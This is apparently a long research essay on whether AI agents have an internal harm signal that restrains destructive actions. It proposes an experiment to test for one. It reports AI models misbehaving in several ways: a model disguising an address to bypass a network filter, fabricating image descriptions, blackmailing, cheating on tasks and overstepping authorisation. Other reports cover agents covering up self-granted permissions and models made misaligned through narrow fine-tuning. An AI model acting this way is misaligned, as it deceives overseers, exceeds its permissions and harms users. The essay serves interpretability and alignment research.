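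Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both the action and a negative connotation. Strengthening a weak feature mainly makes the idea of the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it. When the feature is strong, the negative connotation activates "a guilt/refusal circuit" that competes with the action and can override it.

A simple formula, with invented numbers, shows how this could work:

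score for the action = −3 + 6*f* − 2*f*²

Here *f* is the strength of the feature. The idea of the action adds 6*f*, and the aversion subtracts 2*f*², so the aversion grows faster. The logistic formula then gives these chances:

| Strength of feature | Score | Chance of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% |

If the feature's normal strength is 2, either removing it or raising it to 3 makes the action rare, as in the search for credentials. If its normal strength is 1, raising it to 1.5 makes the action more common, and raising it further makes the action rare, as in the other settings. At a strength of 2, the aversion subtracts 8 points but the model still takes the action 73% of the time, as in the disk-space example, where other factors outweighed the agent's signal.

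Other curves would fit the results equally well, so the evidence for the aversion has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic points out that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative and intense. But such emotions tend to have similar vectors, so these are not ten independent pieces of evidence. The closest three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", none of which is guilt, and their cosines with the feature were only 0.13. The similarity is probably real, because two random directions in a space with 5,120 dimensions, the size used in Qwen3-32B, typically have a cosine of about 0.01. But it is small, since any one of these emotions accounts for only about 1.7% of the feature's direction (0.13 squared).

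The refusals are better evidence, because they show that strengthening the feature does more than make the model less inclined to keep searching, but they could have a simpler cause. Anthropic's usual method adds the steering vector at every token, which would include those in the user's original request. This may make the model treat an ordinary request as one for dangerous code, and refuse it through the same mechanism that stops it from helping someone build a bomb. Zhao and colleagues similarly made models refuse harmless requests by adding a harmfulness direction. If this is what happened, the model was refusing the user's request rather than restraining its own behaviour. Steering only at the tokens where the agent plans and writes its own commands would help distinguish these explanations.

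The feature passes half of the causation test, since strengthening it far enough made the harmful action rarer. Weakening it should have made the action more common, but that also made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation predicts this result, since it holds that weakening the feature removes both the idea of the action and the aversion to it. But researchers haven't yet removed the aversion by itself. One way to try would be to disable refusal and then strengthen the feature again. If Anthropic is right, the misconduct should then keep rising instead of falling.

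The aversion's effect at normal strength is also unclear, since the feature was active in the original run and the model still kept searching. The experiment shows that researchers can trigger a form of restraint in the model, but not that this restraint had any effect before they intervened.

The evidence that steering inhibits only harmful behaviour is even weaker. The task of fixing a bug and submitting the change was harmless, but the steered model declined to proceed with it instead of only abandoning the search for credentials. Anthropic doesn't report what the same steering does to an agent that is behaving well. An agent that refused whenever it read risky-looking code would be of little use to security engineers, who regularly read such code.

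Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing inside a model connects its knowledge of harm to restraint. It also suggests that developers should be careful about suppressing features for dangerous actions. Suppressing them kept the model from thinking of the search in this transcript, but if Anthropic is right, it would also weaken the aversion the model needs when the idea comes from elsewhere, such as a user.

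### Emotions or situations

Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, offers a different explanation of the emotion results. The model may represent features of its situation, such as how few options remain, how closely someone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from stories about desperate characters will partly capture having few options. Steering the model with this vector can change its behaviour even if no state in the model works like desperation.

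Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent how few options an agent has and how much the agent needs to hide something. If stories about desperation vary mostly in the first number, the "desperate" vector will point along (1, 0). An agent with few options and nothing to hide, at (4, 0), gets a reading of 4. An agent with plenty of options that is hiding a rule violation, at (0, 4), gets a reading of 0, although it may well be more dangerous than the first agent.

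Peiris's best evidence is that the paranoia and perfectionism vectors had the same effect on destructive actions. Paranoia is a negative emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, but both could make the model act as if it has to be careful. This fits the speed-limiter interpretation, in which the vectors promote caution without marking a particular action as harmful.

Some of Peiris's other arguments are less convincing. In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" reading rose during the genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers positive emotion over a wrong answer anomalous, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong. Peiris also writes that steering towards desperation changed the model's tone but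 not its behaviour. But when Sofroniew and colleagues steered their model towards desperation, it cheated more, sometimes while sounding composed.

Anthropic reported emotion readings for destructive actions and failed tasks, but only SAE features and verbalizer descriptions for the cover-ups. As a test, Peiris suggests applying emotion vectors to the cover-ups, particularly one in which the model gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The verbalizer's descriptions were excited in tone while the model worked out its method, and purely strategic while it hid the result. According to Peiris, emotion readings should persist through both phases if the model has functional emotions, but should go flat during the concealment if the vectors only reflect situations.

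A flat reading would be weaker evidence than this suggests, because the emotion readings in Sonnet 4.5 could also fade quickly. Someone who believes in functional emotions therefore needn't expect excitement to last into the cover-up. The order of events in failed tasks may be more informative. Peiris argues that if SAE features for reward hacking rise before or with the "desperate" reading, the desperation is a by-product of the situation and not the cause of the cheating. An easier check would be to measure how similar the concealment features are to the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for unsafe code.

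An internal state could inhibit harmful actions whether we call it "unease" or "risky situation". The name matters more to a company that monitors its agents because, if Peiris is right, a company that watched only the emotion vectors could miss an agent covering up what it had done.

### What later models add

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking destructive actions, that they are transgressive. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes much broader monitoring than for Mythos Preview. For most of post-training, Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and other concerns on every transcript. An AI investigator then examined worrying transcripts for mismatches between the model's activations and its stated reasoning, mainly using a newer verbalizer. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way but never trained the model directly on the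 probe scores, which might have taught it to misbehave without setting off the probes.

In one test, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web page, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then disguised the address to get past the filter. At those tokens, the verbalizer described a deliberate trick to bypass the filter. In another test, the model described in detail an image it had never received, while the verbalizer repeatedly described the answer as a fabrication.

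Neither case involves destroyed data. In the web-page case, the command contained the disguised address, so a careful reader could have spotted the trick without looking at the activations. Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can hallucinate. By itself, its output shows that the model associates certain concepts with its situation, but not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. "Aware" should therefore mean only that the relevant concepts are present. These cases did not include steering, so they are evidence about what the model represents but not about what causes its behaviour.

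Mythos 5's awareness doesn't guarantee restraint. In another test, Anthropic gave models computer tasks that they could not complete as intended, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. An overeager model might write the missing email itself and send it. Mythos 5 used such workarounds slightly more often than Mythos Preview, although instructions against them still made them less common.

Models also stop for reasons unrelated to harm, so an early stop is not by itself evidence of restraint. When a user asked Mythos 5 to search a knowledge base exhaustively, it made one tool call and stopped. The verbalizer described a token budget about to run out, but a counter in the text showed 2.43 million tokens remaining.

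Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, a later model, is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries. This agrees with the UK AISI replays, in which Opus 5.5 never attacked. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. If one mechanism controlled both kinds of restraint, they should usually improve together, so the difference suggests that refusing a user and holding back from a destructive action rely at least partly on different mechanisms. However, this is only behavioural evidence. Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate security work more often than the other models, and training it to help with that work may have separately lowered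 its refusal rate.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used an AI judge to score internal readings from 1 to 10. As cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, scores from 2 to 5 mean that the evidence for a state is weak or that the state isn't connected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. For awareness of being tested, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6. A similar score for representations of harm would help separate a signal that is merely present from one that affects the action. But the judge only reads the transcript and the readings and doesn't intervene on either, so it could mistake a coincidence for a connection.

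## Models compared before and after training

Nearly all the models discussed so far had already been post-trained, so the evidence about them can't show whether they once had more restraint. Hubbard claims they did. In Hubbard's account, a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, absorbs morality and logic from human writing. Hubbard says that fluent reasoning and a sense that errors and harm matter were "once coupled in base models", and that post-training separated them.

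Hubbard's evidence for this is mostly about models' general abilities. The essay cites reports that safety training lowers scores on tests of reading and reasoning, by 7% to 32% for reasoning, and the impressions of people who found early models more coherent. But a model could get worse at reasoning without becoming more likely to delete someone's photographs. A better test is to put a base model and its post-trained version in the same situation, one that gives them a reason to misbehave, and see which misbehaves more.

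### The same transcripts continued by both models

Anthropic compared the base model of Mythos Preview with the final post-trained model. Researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one just before the misconduct, and had both models continue it. They then measured how often each model committed the same misconduct. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness (doing more than the user had authorised) increased most over post-training. Deception and destructive actions became modestly less common.

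The increase was in misconduct that helps to finish a task, which suggests that post-training strengthened the push to finish tasks. If it had cut a general link between harm and restraint, all four should have become more common. A stronger push to finish can make cheating more common without any loss of restraint. Suppose a harm signal subtracts 3 points from the score for cheating both before and after post-training, while the push to finish grows from 2 points to 5. The chance of cheating then rises from 27% to 88%.

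The choice of transcripts alone could also produce an apparent increase, because every one came from a post-trained model that had just misbehaved. For example, suppose two situations come up equally often. In the first, the post-trained model cheats 50% of the time and the base model 10%, and in the second the rates are reversed. The two models cheat equally often overall, but five-sixths of the transcripts in which the post-trained model cheated would come from the first situation. If both models were rerun on all the selected transcripts, the post-trained model would cheat about 43% of the time and the base model about 17%.

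A different problem makes the base model look worse. A base model has no assistant character, so if it is asked to free some disk space, it might write an agent's commands, forum replies, or a list of similar exercises. If a transcript shows an agent that has already bent two rules, the base model will probably predict that the agent bends a third. Anthropic warns that the base model may be responding to subtle misconduct already in the transcripts, and that its natural behaviour as a coding agent is "fundamentally difficult to define".

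These two problems bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody knows by how much, so the modest decreases in deception and destruction are only weak evidence that post-training helped. But the difficulty of defining a base model's behaviour is a problem for Hubbard too. If a base model is as careful or reckless as the text it is continuing, it has no settled restraint for later training to remove.

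Anthropic also compared the two models' activations on the same text. Emotion vectors were mostly about as active in both models, while vectors for rigour were more active after post-training. In the steering experiments, such vectors made the model think more and take fewer destructive actions, so post-training seems to have added some caution. The rigour vectors might be more active only because they fit the post-trained model better, if the researchers computed them on that model, but then the emotion vectors' activity should probably have changed too.

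Attempts to trace the changes in behaviour to particular features mostly failed. Steering with the same feature often had different effects before and after post-training. This is compatible with Hubbard's claim, since a feature that restrained the base model might no longer restrain the post-trained one, but Anthropic describes no such case. Searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the misconduct was sometimes more useful. It suggested that at least some of the change came from examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour, rather than from a change in a general mechanism.

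### How narrow training spreads

In the first study cited in Hubbard's essay, later training clearly made a model behave worse. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes but didn't mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as telling a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1, trained the same way, gave them about 50% of the time.

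This is emergent misalignment, and it seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant. The same insecure code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance for teaching. Training on number sequences can also cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, which produced many numbers like 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone. GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data.

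Models trained on insecure code showed broad misconduct but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to accept such requests complied with them but did not show the same broad misconduct. This separation in behaviour agrees with the results from Opus 5.5, where refusing users and avoiding destructive actions were also separable.

Betley and colleagues also tested whether post-training makes models vulnerable, by repeating the experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After training on code, the base model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a small web application. The base model then gave misaligned answers at a high rate if it had been trained on insecure code, but not if it had been trained on secure code. The rate after insecure code was higher than the post-trained version's under the same conditions.

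Base models resisted this training less well than post-trained models, the opposite of what we would expect if base models had a firm link between harm and restraint that post-training weakened. The comparison is rough because some answers are hard to classify. For example, a line of code that displays "join my cult" could equally count as insecure code or as misalignment. Betley and colleagues therefore advise caution about the exact rates. They also cite an OpenAI study that found stronger emergent misalignment in models trained only to be helpful than in safety-trained ones, which again suggests that safety training gives some protection.

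The same OpenAI study used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause. Training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened several features, including one for a "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers found directions whose removal reduced the misconduct. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples also reduced it, even when they covered a different subject.

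That recovery matters for Hubbard's metaphor because it suggests that training on insecure code probably made the model play a different character, while the old character's restraint remained available. If the insecure code had destroyed that restraint, a little harmless training on another subject would be unlikely to bring it back.

### Giving a model psychopathic traits

Two studies tried to give models something like psychopathy. Both used the Dark Triad, a group of three personality traits: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) first measured these traits in 318 people. Those with more psychopathic traits reported less concern for others and more enjoyment of others' suffering.

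The researchers then fine-tuned seven post-trained models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on personality questionnaires in which every item was given its most extreme answer. The smallest training set had 36 items. None of the items were instructions to lie or endorse harm, but the effects spread to other tests. In dilemmas where the harm is wrong both by its consequences and by moral rules, the original models endorsed it 22% of the time. Versions trained on psychopathic answers endorsed it 50% of the time, and versions trained on Machiavellian answers 54%. The psychopathic versions rated their own ability to read emotions slightly higher than the originals did (3.8 out of 5, up from 3.6), but they also reported enjoying other people's suffering much more.

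This is roughly the profile Hubbard describes, in which understanding remains but concern is gone. But it appeared only after extra training, so it is hard to see as the normal condition of a post-trained model. Hubbard could reply that a psychopath can also give good answers on a questionnaire. The change in the models' answers to the dilemmas is harder to dismiss this way, although those answers are hypothetical too. The fine-tuned models were also poor general assistants, because they had overfitted to short answers.

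Lulla and colleagues suspect that models learn a psychopathic character from human writing during pretraining, and that safety training suppresses it without removing it. They base this on the original models scoring lowest on psychopathy and fine-tuning raising that score most. But a low starting score also leaves the most room to rise, so this is only a guess. If they are right, safety training does not suppress the character very securely.

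Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, produced a similar profile without training the model. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questionnaire items as a manipulative character and as a kind one, and found the SAE features that differed most between the two. Steering the model with three of these features (manipulation, ignoring social expectations and acting without consequences) raised its callousness score from 1.8 to 3.7 out of 5. Its score for understanding emotions fell only from 3.9 to 3.5. On 12 short scenarios, including one about taking credit for a team's work, its average answer rose from 1.4 to 2.2, where 5 is the most antisocial.

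They also steered with features they had found by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic". The model then described itself as darker, but its choices in the scenarios didn't change. Similarly, in the workplace scenarios, the state behind a model's verdicts had little effect on its choice of action.

Berg and Lulla conclude that deception uses separate pathways, because steering made the model more exploitative but no more deceptive. Their evidence is weak. In their main deception test, the model gave the same answers in every condition, even when told to be Machiavellian. It also recommended the same option after they swapped the payoffs, so it apparently wasn't weighing them. Two of the 12 scenarios provide better evidence, because the Machiavellian prompt changed the model's answers and steering didn't. The study also used a single model, with five trials per condition, and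 subtracting the features made the model endorse more harm instead of less.

### Training a model to give moral advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to talk about ethics changes its behaviour. If describing harm has no connection with restraint, such training should have no effect. After Claude 4 models had blackmailed a fictional executive, researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it then blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in simulated scenarios.

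| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% or less |

In the advice examples, the user had a reasonable aim and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The model only discussed what to do and never had to resist anything itself. Training on these examples nearly eliminated the model's own misconduct in the tests, using a small fraction of the text that direct training needed. It also reduced misbehaviour more than direct training did in a broader automated assessment.

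Training on moral advice helped little unless Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Similarly, examples of good behaviour helped much more when the model also gave good reasons for it. So what a model learns to say about harm seems to affect what it does, but learning to talk fluently about morality isn't enough on its own.

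These experiments didn't measure activations. The training may have strengthened an internal state that inhibits harmful actions, or it may have taught the model to write out ethical considerations before acting, so that the text made harmful actions less likely. In one example, a trained model listed five options, including blackmail, and gave reasons for rejecting them before choosing to comply with the shutdown.

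Kutasov and colleagues also asked where the blackmail came from, and their answer is nearly the opposite of Hubbard's. They think that safety training, which was almost all chat without tools, left a gap where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in such stories often do. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, presumably because that moved it further from the character that post-training had shaped.

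Changing the base model's predictions about how AIs behave also helped. In one comparison, a base model with only generic chat training blackmailed in 65% of runs. Training it first on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered this to 19%. In these experiments the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and behaviour kept getting better, although Hubbard says that a base model's alignment gets thinner with every later stage. The reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning on coding tasks would do. Betley and colleagues cite research in which training on reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, and *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't claim to prevent models from learning to cheat when training rewards it.

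Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic about such training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on scenarios like the blackmail test. It almost stopped blackmailing, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

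The advice method may also have limits. According to Kutasov and colleagues, every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards had training of this general kind. That presumably includes Mythos 5, which could describe attacking a stranger's software project as harmful but attacked it anyway. The blackmail tests are short and present an obvious moral choice, whereas Mythos 5 was far into a long technical task. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave during such tasks.

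### Whether post-training cut a link

The comparisons support one of Hubbard's claims, that training after pretraining can make a model behave worse. Such training made Mythos Preview more prone to cheating and overreach, and training on a few thousand bad examples can affect a model's behaviour far outside the subject of those examples. Lindsey's statement also fits Hubbard's complaint that alignment can look better in tests than it is.

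Comparisons of models before and after training mostly contradict the idea that base models were well aligned to begin with. The base models in these experiments blackmailed, continued other agents' misconduct and were easily led into further misconduct. Safety training usually reduced such behaviour. In OLMo, the later stages of training also strengthened refusal and separated the weights that produce harmful answers from the other weights.

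None of this measures how much an internal state that marks an action as harmful reduces the chance of that action. Post-training could have weakened this effect in long agentic tasks while adding new restraint in chat. Overall rates of misconduct can't show whether that happened or the effect was always weak in such tasks.

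## How an experiment could test for the signal

To measure how much an internal state holds an agent back, researchers would have to change the state while the agent works and see whether it does more harm. Chen and colleagues came close to doing this with their workplace scenarios. The five-step study described here would extend their method to several kinds of harm, with agents that run commands on a simulated computer.

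### Step 1: Build pairs of tasks that share an action

Each pair needs an action that does harm in one task and none in the other. For example, both versions of the request to free some disk space could include a note that `photos_backup` is a copy of the photographs on the user's laptop. A status file reads "laptop failed, phone working" in the harmful version and "phone failed, laptop working" in the harmless one. Deleting the folder destroys the only remaining copy in the harmful version but not in the harmless one. The two status files contain the same four words, so a probe that had learned to detect only alarming words couldn't tell them apart.

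Both versions should also offer a harmless way to finish the task, such as compressing old log files, that takes about as many commands. Otherwise an agent could spare the folder only by giving up.

Some recent test sets use similar pairs. *AURA-Eval* (2026) keeps every step the agent takes word for word and changes only the context, so the same behaviour goes from safe to unsafe. *AgentBoundary* (2026) makes four versions of each task with the same topic and tools but different permissions and consequences. One version looks risky but is harmless and authorised, so a good agent should complete it.

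This study, too, should vary permission separately from harm, because harmful actions are usually also forbidden. In half the pairs, the user could say that the agent may delete anything on the disk. In those pairs, when the deletion would destroy the photographs, a harm signal should still be high, but a state that only marks rule-breaking should be low.

Harmless twins also show whether an agent can do the task. *SEAM* (2026) uses them to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent, UI-TARS-1.5, finished only 60% of the harmless tasks, so its rate of harmful actions partly reflects its limited ability.

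The agent should discover the danger for itself. In *SEAM*, adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction cut the rate of harmful actions to 1–22% in every general-purpose model, 16 to 81 percentage points lower than when the hazard appeared only on the screen. A study that put the danger in the request would therefore mostly measure how the agent responds to requests.

But an agent that has to discover the danger may miss it. To check, researchers could pause a run, copy it, and ask the copy whether deleting the folder would lose any photographs. The original would continue without being asked, because the question itself might prompt a judgement of harm. If the copies usually answer wrongly, the pair can't test restraint and researchers should drop it.

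### Step 2: Record activations just before the action

Researchers would cut each run off after the delete command but before the folder's name, and record the activations at every layer. If they paste identical agent steps into both versions, as *AURA-Eval* does, any difference in activations at those steps must come from the status file. They should average the activations over the whole command as well as read them at single tokens, because single-token readings can mislead.

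The experimenters would also need runs in which the agent writes its own steps, since it might never have taken the pasted ones. In these runs, recording should start when the agent first considers the folder, because it may have little left to decide by the time it has typed most of a delete command.

### Step 3: Find a candidate on some kinds of harm and test it on others

The simplest candidate for the signal is the average difference in activations between the harmful and harmless versions of each task. Researchers could compute it from tasks about lost data and leaked passwords, then test it on tasks about mistaken payments and unsafe instructions to machinery. Chen and colleagues similarly set aside whole families of scenarios for testing. For their probes, they also removed giveaway words such as ALLOW and BLOCK, and varied the names and phrasing.

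A harm signal may involve more than one direction. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a nonlinear probe on each layer, extract one or more directions from each probe, and combine the results across layers. The method usually detected concepts better than the best single layer did, and it can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts.

The candidate signal should come from agent runs rather than chat. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a model refused 58% of harmful requests in chat format but 3% of the same requests in agent format. A refusal direction computed in agent format separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly than in chat, with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

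The experiment could also include cases where the agent makes a mistake. If the agent misreads the status file and infers that the laptop works, a real harm signal should be low even though the deletion would destroy the photographs.

### Step 4: Strengthen and remove the candidate

Let *v* be the candidate direction, scaled to length 1, and *z* the activations. The reading is then *z* · *v*. To remove the signal without pushing the model into an unusual state, researchers can set the reading to its average in the harmless twin:

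new *z* = *z* + (harmless average − *z* · *v*)*v*

Suppose the reading is 5 in the harmful version and averages 2 in the harmless one. Removing the signal then means subtracting 3*v*, and strengthening it could mean adding 3*v*. The control for each is a change of the same size in a random direction. Researchers should make these changes only where the agent reasons and writes commands, because making them in the user's request might trigger an ordinary refusal.

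They would then measure harmful actions, harmless actions, refusals, and how long the agent deliberates before acting. On a simulated computer, they can count harmful and harmless actions by checking whether the folder still exists. Other outcomes need a judge, and judges make mistakes. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a GPT-4o judge agreed with a human in 86% of cases on whether a response was harmful.

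The list includes deliberation because a candidate signal might inhibit harm only by making the agent stop to think, as some vectors may have done in Mythos Preview. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment while holding the written reasoning fixed.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in which a model gave a verdict and then chose an action later in the same text. Pushing the activations towards BLOCK just before the verdict made a BLOCK verdict much more likely. But when they fixed the written verdict as BLOCK in every run, the push affected the later choice no more than a random push did. In another test, they replaced the state behind the verdict with the state from a matching scenario with the opposite policy. In Mistral, this strongly changed the action only if it also changed the written verdict. So the written verdict again seems to have mattered more than the state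 behind it.

### Step 5: Remove it and ask for a description and an apology

Every run should start from the same transcript, in which the agent has already deleted the photographs, because an agent that deleted them has more to apologise for than one that didn't. Researchers would then ask the model to describe the harm and apologise, removing the candidate direction in some runs and a random direction in others.

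Experimenters could remove the candidate signal only while the model rereads the delete command, to test whether the apology depends on the state the agent was in when it acted. Or they could keep the signal removed while the model writes, to test whether it can produce the apology without the signal. Graders who don't know which condition each apology came from would check its facts, such as whose photographs were lost, and rate it.

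If removing the signal changes neither, the words do not depend on it. If removing it also makes harmful actions more common, Hubbard would be right that a good apology is no evidence of restraint, but wrong that the model has nothing to restrain it.

A small study can easily miss a real change, so researchers need to define "unchanged" in advance. Suppose graders rate apologies on a five-point scale, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and researchers count any difference under 0.3 points as unchanged. If there is truly no difference, they would need about 190 apologies per condition for an 80% chance of showing that any difference is under 0.3 points.

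### What four hypotheses predict

The first four steps can distinguish four hypotheses about the model. The last column of the table also requires a comparison with harmful requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* has a suitable design, in which the user gives the same web address in both conditions but asks the agent either to use the page for something harmful or to summarise it.

| Hypothesis | Reading before a harmful action | Strengthening the candidate | Removing the candidate | Removing it when the request is harmful |
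|---|---|---|---|---|
| No representation | Same as in the harmless twin on new kinds of harm | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction |
| Representation without influence | Higher than in the harmless twin | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction |
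| Gate on requests only | Same as in the twin, or higher but without influence | Possibly more refusals of any request, but no selective drop in harmful actions | No selective rise in harmful actions | More compliance |
| General inhibitory signal that can be outweighed | Higher than in the harmless twin, including on new kinds of harm | Fewer harmful actions, little change in harmless ones | More harmful actions, little change in harmless ones | More compliance |

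For the gate, the candidate in the last column would come from harmful requests, because harmless requests might not activate it.

Evidence for the fourth hypothesis is easy to miss if the agent is under so much pressure to finish that it does harm in nearly every run, as Mythos 5 did. Experimenters should therefore use pilot runs to find a level of pressure at which the agent does harm in some runs but not most.

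If a model judges harm only when asked, its readings during the task would match what the first hypothesis predicts, but they should rise in the copies that researchers pause and question.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, suppose the agent takes the harmful action in 20% of runs when researchers remove a random direction and in 30% when they remove the candidate direction. In the harmless twin, it takes the same action in 50% of runs under both conditions, because compressing the logs is just as good a choice.

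| Task | Random direction removed | Candidate removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Harmless | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The difference in differences is (30 − 20) − (50 − 50) = 10 points. Subtracting any general increase in activity from the rise in harmful actions tests whether the candidate specifically restrains harm.

For the rise from 20% to 30%, the usual formula gives the number of runs per condition:

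*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise of this size at 80%. The two products measure how much the results vary by luck. Showing that the difference in differences is above zero takes more runs, because luck also affects the harmless tasks. Adding the two terms for the harmless tasks, 0.5 × 0.5 each, gives about 680 runs in each of the four conditions.

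The harmless rate is deliberately set at 50%. Suppose that removing the candidate makes the agent more likely to take any action, harmful or not, by adding 0.54 to every action's score. Harmful actions would rise from 20% to 30%. If harmless actions started at 95%, they could rise only to 97%, and the difference in differences of 8 points would look like restraint specific to harm. If they started at 50%, they would rise to 63%, a larger increase than for harmful actions, so the result would not look like a harm signal.

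These calculations treat every run as independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared variants of Mistral Large in ten scenarios, with 240 runs of each. One variant took the harmful action in 55% of runs in one scenario and 96% in another. The gap between two of the variants ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points across scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 8. For the pooled result, the paper sensibly compares the ten scenario rates instead of treating the 2,400 runs as independent.

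If the effect of removing the signal varied that much, ten scenarios with 29 runs each would measure the average rise with a standard error of 4.4 points. Spreading the same 290 runs per condition over 58 scenarios, with five runs each, would lower the standard error to 3.7 points. So researchers should write more scenarios before they run each one more often.

### What the tools can get wrong

An activation verbalizer might describe the agent as knowing that the deletion is harmful, but its training does not reward true statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic trains these verbalizers. One model turns an activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation.

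The text therefore contains made-up claims. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were true more often when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred over several tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the passage, and a claim that the agent feels uneasy about a deletion is much harder to check.

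A verbalizer may also report its own knowledge instead of what the activations contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two other methods on models with 8 billion weights. On a standard set of questions, the better method was right 64% of the time with Llama, the same as a model that saw only the original text. They also taught a verbalizer facts about made-up people, then gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. The verbalizer still answered 12% to 50% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject and method. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each question had ten or fewer possible answers, but a verbalizer that reported only what the activations contained should not have been able to answer.

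In a study of harm, the verbalizer might classify a command as dangerous and report that classification as the agent's. As a simple control, researchers can give another model only the transcript and check whether it writes the same description.

A steering experiment gives better evidence that Anthropic's verbalizers capture something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and turned the difference between the two versions into a steering vector. With this vector, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than with a random one. Researchers could make a candidate harm signal the same way, by changing "only copy" to "spare copy" in a description.

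If a verbalizer doesn't mention harm, that is only weak evidence that the agent has no harm signal. Activation oracles are similar tools that answer questions about activations, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of such tools' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make the tools less vague and less likely to invent details. Their changes made the tools more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

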